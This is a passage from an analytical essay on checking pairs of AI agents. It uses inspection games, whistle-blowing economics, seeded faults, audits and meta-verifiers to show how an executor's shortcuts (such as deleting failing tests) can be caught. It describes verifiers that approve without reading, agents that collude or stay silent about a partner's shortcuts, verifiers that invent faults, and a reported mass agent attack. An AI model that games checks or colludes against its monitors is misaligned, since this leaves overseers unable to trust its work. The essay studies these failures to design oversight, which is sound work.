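| A weaker, different model | 3.0% | 34% | 88.5% | 95.3% |

The weaker model is the better partner only if the pair chooses correctly in more than about 87% of these disagreements. A reliable test might achieve that, but a discussion in which the more confident agent wins probably won't. In an executor-verifier pair, the same problem appears as false alarms, which cause needless revisions.

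In the simulated job market, accuracy outweighed diversity. Firms were most successful at hiring the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models' errors were more similar than those of randomly selected models, but each model was more accurate.

### Tests that are not models

The result of running a test doesn't depend on what a model predicts the program will do. But if a model writes the test, the test can have the same gaps as the model's reasoning. If the executor and the verifier both overlook mail scanners, neither will write a test for them.

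Comparing two versions of a program also can't reveal an error that both make in the same way. Before Knight and Leveson's experiment, some engineers had proposed running two programs on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed, which saves the work of finding the right answers. Knight and Leveson could find shared errors because they had a separate trusted version.

Random inputs save people from having to think of each case, but finding a rare fault takes many tests. One student's program had a fault that caused 607 failures in the million tests. A fault that rare has about an 89% chance of getting through 200 random tests, and this one did. For the reset page, even a million random links would not help if the test program opened each one only once and never sent it through a real mail service.

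A developer can also measure how often a particular pair fails together by running it on realistic tasks with known answers and recording which tasks each agent gets wrong, or which of the executor's errors the verifier misses. Two peers that each fail on 10% of 200 tasks would both fail on about two of them if their errors were independent, but on about 13 if they shared hard cases as in the example. That difference is large enough to notice, and the 13 tasks would show the developer where a test or a person is needed. The tasks should include faults that users reported after release, such as reset links that had already expired when clicked, because the agents and their tests have already missed them.

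## Will each agent report the other, and who checks the verifier

A verifier that could find a fault may still not report it. It may approve the work without looking, as some of the verifiers described earlier did, or it may notice its partner's shortcut and stay silent because the partner overlooks the verifier's own shortcuts. Economists have studied both problems in people. Their models assume that agents weigh gains against losses, which language models may not do.

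### Checking as a game

Suppose the executor can write the password-reset page properly or take a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The verifier can check carefully or approve without looking. Economists call this an inspection game. The executor gains *g* if a shortcut goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the verifier catches it. The verifier loses *c* whenever it checks carefully and gains *B* if it catches a shortcut.

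Neither agent can stick to one strategy. If the verifier always checked, the executor would never take a shortcut, and the verifier would spend resources on checks that found nothing. If the verifier then stopped checking, the executor would always take shortcuts, and checking would become worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both agents choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

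If the verifier checks with probability *q*, a shortcut brings the executor (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average. This is zero when:

*q* = *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the executor takes shortcuts at rate *s*, a check brings the verifier *sB* − *c* on average. This is zero when:

*s* = *c*/*B*

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4, *c* = 1 and *B* = 20, the verifier checks 20% of the work and the executor takes shortcuts in 5% of it. The verifier misses four out of five shortcuts, so 4% of all work contains an undetected one.

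A larger penalty does not lower the eventual rate of shortcuts, because *L* does not appear in the formula for that rate. If *L* rises from 4 to 9, the executor at first has reason to stop taking shortcuts. The verifier then finds less and checks less often, until shortcuts are worth the risk again. Checks fall to 10% of the work, while shortcuts stay at 5%. Making checks easier or catches more valuable reduces shortcuts, because the verifier is then willing to check even when shortcuts are rare.

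| Change to the example | Work checked | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Penalty rises from 4 to 9 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Checks cost half as much | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Catches earn twice as much | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Checks find only half of the shortcuts | 40% | 10% | 8% |

Penalties do work if the verifier doesn't choose how often to check. With a penalty of 4, if the harness orders checks on a random 25% of changes, taking a shortcut loses on average. With a penalty of 9, it would need to order checks on only a little over 10%. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude. An automatic penalty for pricing above the market average reduced the collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. However,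 ensuring that the verifier checks carefully is harder than ordering it to check.

### Two agents that watch each other

People who work side by side can often monitor each other more easily than their employer can. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989 working paper, article published in 1990), Varian asks when an employer should leave the monitoring to them. His main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which made small loans to people in groups of four or five. At first only two members could borrow. If they repaid, the next two could apply, and then the fifth. One member's default put everyone's credit at risk, so the members had reason to watch each other. Varian cites a recovery rate of 98%, compared with 30% to 40% for conventional lenders. Members also helped each other with payments, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of monitoring alone.

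In one of Varian's simple models, an employer can hire a monitor that lowers the worker's cost of taking the right action by a dollar or one that raises the cost of taking the wrong action by a dollar. Both make the right action relatively more attractive, but the first also makes the job more attractive, so the employer can pay the worker less. By the same logic, a verifier that gives the executor an easy way to test old links may be more useful than one that only penalizes shortcuts.

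Agents that work closely can also make side deals. Varian considers agents who insure each other against bad results. The employer loses if it also observes the risks they share, because the sharing undoes some of the incentives it chose. But it gains if it can't observe those risks, because agents who bear less risk will accept lower pay.

A side deal can also corrupt the choice of partners. In another of Varian's models, the bank interviews one randomly chosen member of a group and approves or rejects the whole group based on that interview. A borrower whose project is certain to fail can bribe the others with part of its loan to let it join. If everyone borrows at once, honest members refuse the bribe only if a good project returns more than twice the loan. If they borrow in turn and a failure stops later loans, the threshold falls to about 1.67 times the loan for a lone borrower considering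 a partner, and to about 1.33 times for four borrowers considering a fifth.

This suggests making each agent's next task depend on the work it has just approved. For example, a verifier that must build the password reset page on its partner's login code has a reason to reject bad code.

### When silence pays

Now suppose the agents' tasks don't depend on each other. In every round, each agent takes a shortcut worth *g* and can see what the other is doing. Either can report the other for a reward *R*, but a report permanently ends both agents' shortcuts.

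Let *k* be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that reports gives up its own future shortcuts, which are worth:

*kg* + *k*²*g* + *k*³*g* + … = *kg*/(1 − *k*)

The agents therefore stay silent as long as *R* is at most *kg*/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9 and *g* = 1, the limit is 9. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the agents can expect nine more rounds, so a reporter gives up nine shortcuts. With *g* still at 1, the limit is 1 when *k* = 0.5 and 99 when *k* = 0.99.

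The condition shows that two agents can keep silent about each other's shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they will. If each expects the other to report shortcuts, and would lose more from a reported shortcut than it gained, neither will take any.

An agent that reports the other may also be penalized for its own shortcuts. If that penalty is 4, the reward has to exceed 13 instead of 9. Competition authorities remove this obstacle by granting full immunity only to the first cartel member to confess, which also makes each member worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They propose a similar rule for AI agents, with immunity for the first to report and hand over its logs.

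An agent may also fear retaliation, a problem that Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) examine in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. Reports are hard to keep anonymous in a pair, because if the harness opens an investigation only when one agent reports the other, the accused agent knows who reported it. The harness can make it less obvious that there was a report by also opening some investigations at random.

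Large rewards could also lead an agent to report shortcuts that never happened, so the harness has to test a report before rewarding it.

### Whether language models fit the theory

The argument about silence assumes that agents remember how their partners have behaved. An agent that starts every task in a fresh context doesn't, so *k* is effectively zero and staying silent protects no future benefit. Shared notes, a memory tool or comments in the repository can restore that history. Training can also take the place of memory. A model rewarded many times for overlooking a partner's shortcuts may keep doing so even though it remembers none of those occasions.

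The agents also need a stake in the outcome. A language model isn't paid, and a reward mentioned in its prompt may not change its behaviour. Rewards during training do, so *g*, *L* and *B* are easier to interpret there than in everyday use. Idowu and colleagues add that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. A penalty on one agent's reputation may therefore have no effect on the slightly altered agent that replaces it.

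On the other hand, an agent with no memory and no stake might still stay silent, perhaps because its training favours cooperation. Researchers reported in 2026 that models sometimes protect a peer they are supposed to assess. A replication found no significant difference between how models treated AI peers and human ones. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of them is known to have reported the others, or to have been assigned to watch them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the vast majority or all of them had started out with tasks from a benchmark OpenAI was running. The incident is therefore evidence about whether agents report each other unasked, but we can learn little from it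 about a verifier instructed to report.

### Testing the verifier with seeded faults

A third agent could watch the verifier, but then somebody would have to watch the third agent. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyses a chain of guards who monitor one another, have no ethical motives, and can strike corrupt deals with their neighbours to avoid punishment. If rewards and punishments are also limited, monitoring is impossible, so adding more agents to the chain doesn't help. If the harness already knows the right verdict on some of the work, it can use those verdicts to check the verifier without another agent.

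*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; article published in 2012) shows how such knowledge can motivate a monitor. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills each night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

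Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts. Airports test their inspectors similarly, by adding images of bombs to the X-ray screen.

Rahman also works out the payments for a monitor called Robinson who watches a worker called Friday. The employer secretly asks Friday to work with probability *μ* and to shirk the rest of the time. Robinson earns 1/*μ* if he correctly reports that Friday worked, and 1/(1 − *μ*) if he correctly reports that Friday shirked. If Friday shirks 5% of the time, the payments are about $1.05 and $20. Always giving the same report earns Robinson $1 on average. Monitoring earns him $2 on average but costs him $1 in effort, so he is equally well off either way, and slightly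 higher payments would make him prefer to monitor.

The inspection game gives the same 5%. If the harness plants a fault in more than *c*/*B* = 5% of the work, checking is worthwhile for the verifier even when the executor never takes a shortcut. At 6%, for example, a check brings the verifier 0.06 × 20 − 1 = 0.2 on average. The verifier then always checks, so the executor would always lose 4 by taking a shortcut and has no reason to do so. The work then contains planted faults instead of real shortcuts, and the harness can remove all of them, including those the verifier misses.

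The reward must depend on identifying the planted fault. If rejecting the work were enough, a verifier that rejected everything without reading it would earn 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, more than it would earn by checking.

Checking everything also takes five times as much work as checking 20%. The harness can avoid most of that work by sending the verifier a random 25% of the changes, planting faults in 6% of those, and not telling the executor which changes it will send. With a penalty of 4, this is still enough checking to deter shortcuts. Similarly, in Rahman's contract, the employer asks Robinson to monitor only some of the time.

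The contract is vulnerable to collusion because Friday knows when he has orders to shirk. If he tells Robinson, Robinson can collect his pay without monitoring. Rahman finds payments that give Friday no reason to tell Robinson the truth, but they can't stop Robinson from buying the information. With a pair of AI agents, the harness can avoid this by planting the fault after the executor has finished, so the executor has nothing to reveal. Asking Friday to shirk also wastes his work, so Rahman suggests asking him for something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. A harness can likewise preserve the executor's work by planting the fault in a copy of the code.

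Seeded faults are useful even if rewards don't influence the verifier, because they measure its detection rate. If it finds all of 60 seeded faults, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like them. If 6% of changes contain a seeded fault, it takes about 1,000 changes to collect 60. We learn little from this about other kinds of faults, including honest errors that both agents tend to make. A verifier may also learn to recognize which faults were planted. A harness can make seeded faults more realistic by reusing faults from old versions of the software.

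### Random audits

A person can also recheck a random sample of the verifier's approvals, but these audits expose a careless verifier only when the sampled work is faulty. Suppose the verifier approves everything unread, 5% of the work contains a shortcut, and a person rechecks 20% of the approvals. The audits will expose only 1% of the skipped checks, so the penalty for exposure would have to be about 100 times the benefit of skipping a check to make checking worthwhile. With seeded faults in 6% of the work and no audits, a penalty of about 17 times the benefit would be enough.

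An auditor can do better by reading the verifier's record of actions. The record may show that the verifier never opened the reset page, even if the page had no faults. If the record shows every skipped check in the 20% sample, a penalty of 5 is enough.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits of the agent doing the work. In the simulation, a trader proposed financial transactions and a risk manager accepted or rejected them, with both agents running on GPT-4.1. The trader supported each proposal with a short explanation and a few claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited some proposals at random, and the audits always had access to the truth.

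Their condition for deterring a misleading claim is the same as in the inspection game if honest and misleading claims take the same effort to write. The chance of detection has to be at least *V*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the trader's gain from getting a bad proposal accepted and *L* is its loss if an audit detects the deception. They varied *V* and *L* and kept the audit rate at 30%.

| *V* and *L* | Audit rate needed to deter | Accepted proposals that broke the limits |
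|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Each row averages five sets of 200 proposals. Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low rates as evidence that audits deter deception. But their own formula implies that the audits in the first two rows were too rare to deter it, and far too rare in the second. Another result also counts against deterrence. When each audit checked one of the four claims instead of all four, no audit failed and only 0.6% of accepted proposals broke the limits, even though a proposal with one false claim had just a 7.5% chance of being caught. The trader may have reported honestly regardless of the stakes, or the risk manager's other rules may have kept out the bad proposals.

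The claim format had a more visible effect. The risk manager accepted over 96% of borderline but acceptable proposals when they included the claims. Without the claims, it accepted about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. But this difference largely follows from the experiment's rules, which told the risk manager to reject borderline proposals without claims unless they were clearly safe. Bańka and Chudziak did not test plain written explanations without the fixed claims. They also tested only single encounters, so their results don't show whether audits would break a silence between agents that keep working together.

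### Exchanging roles

If the agents take turns, the verifier will later have its own work checked. Varian models a case where one agent works while the other waits its turn and can advise it. An adviser with better methods can teach them to the worker. But it may prefer to let the worker fail, so that it can pass as equally unskilled and get easier terms when its own turn comes.

The employer can prevent this by fixing the terms for the second turn in advance so that the adviser gains nothing by holding back. It must keep to those terms even when a poor first result shows that the second agent is unskilled and the employer would now prefer to demand more. A harness can make this promise credible because its rules stay the same between turns unless somebody changes them.

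Exchanging roles also gives each agent a way to punish the other. If the verifier rejects the reset page today, its partner can reject its work tomorrow, and both may end up approving everything. Regulators face a similar danger when an overseer becomes too familiar with an industry, and Idowu and colleagues note that agencies respond by rotating their staff.

Under the silence condition, rotating partners could reduce the reward needed to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose an agent is paired at random with one of ten partners in each round, and reporting one of them ends only the shortcuts they take together. With *k* = 0.9 and *g* = 1, the agent still expects nine more rounds, but only 0.9 of them with the partner it reports, so the reward needed falls from 9 to 0.9. If there are only two agents, the harness can achieve a similar effect by clearing their contexts between tasks and hiding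 who reviewed what. None of these measures removes leniency that both agents learned in training.

### Checking the faults that the verifier reports

Seeded faults and audits reveal what a verifier misses, but a verifier may also invent faults. This causes needless revisions and can turn a reward for reporting faults into a reward for lying. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier described the problems in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close that score was to a human expert's, so a verifier that gave the correct score could earn the full reward even if it described errors that did not exist.

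They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with invented reasons no longer earned the full reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise that rating, so the improvement may partly reflect learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

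This arrangement avoids some of the regress because the second model has an easier job. Shao and colleagues say that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn how to do it. In the password feature, discovering that a link works twice may take imagination, but anyone who receives that report can check it by clicking the link twice.

The researchers later used the same idea to label new proofs without experts. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the second check assessed each reported problem several times and kept it only if most of those assessments confirmed it. A proof got a low score if enough analyses with confirmed problems gave it that score, and a perfect score if no analysis found a genuine problem. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process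 replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model that writes the proofs for reporting its own mistakes. The model had to grade its own proof, and 76% of its reward depended on the proof and 24% on whether the self-assessment was accurate and well-founded. A worthless proof that the model graded as worthless could still earn 0.24 out of 1, while the same proof graded as perfect earned nothing. This resembles leniency for a cartel member who confesses, except that a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes just to report them.

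The second model looks only at problems that the verifier reported, so it can't catch any that the verifier missed. Shao and colleagues dealt with missed problems by repeating the check. In the tests that used the most compute, the system stopped revising a proof once it had passed 64 separate checks. Experts graded the best proofs and gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. One model wrote the proofs and did all 64 checks, so an error that it consistently overlooks could pass every one of them.
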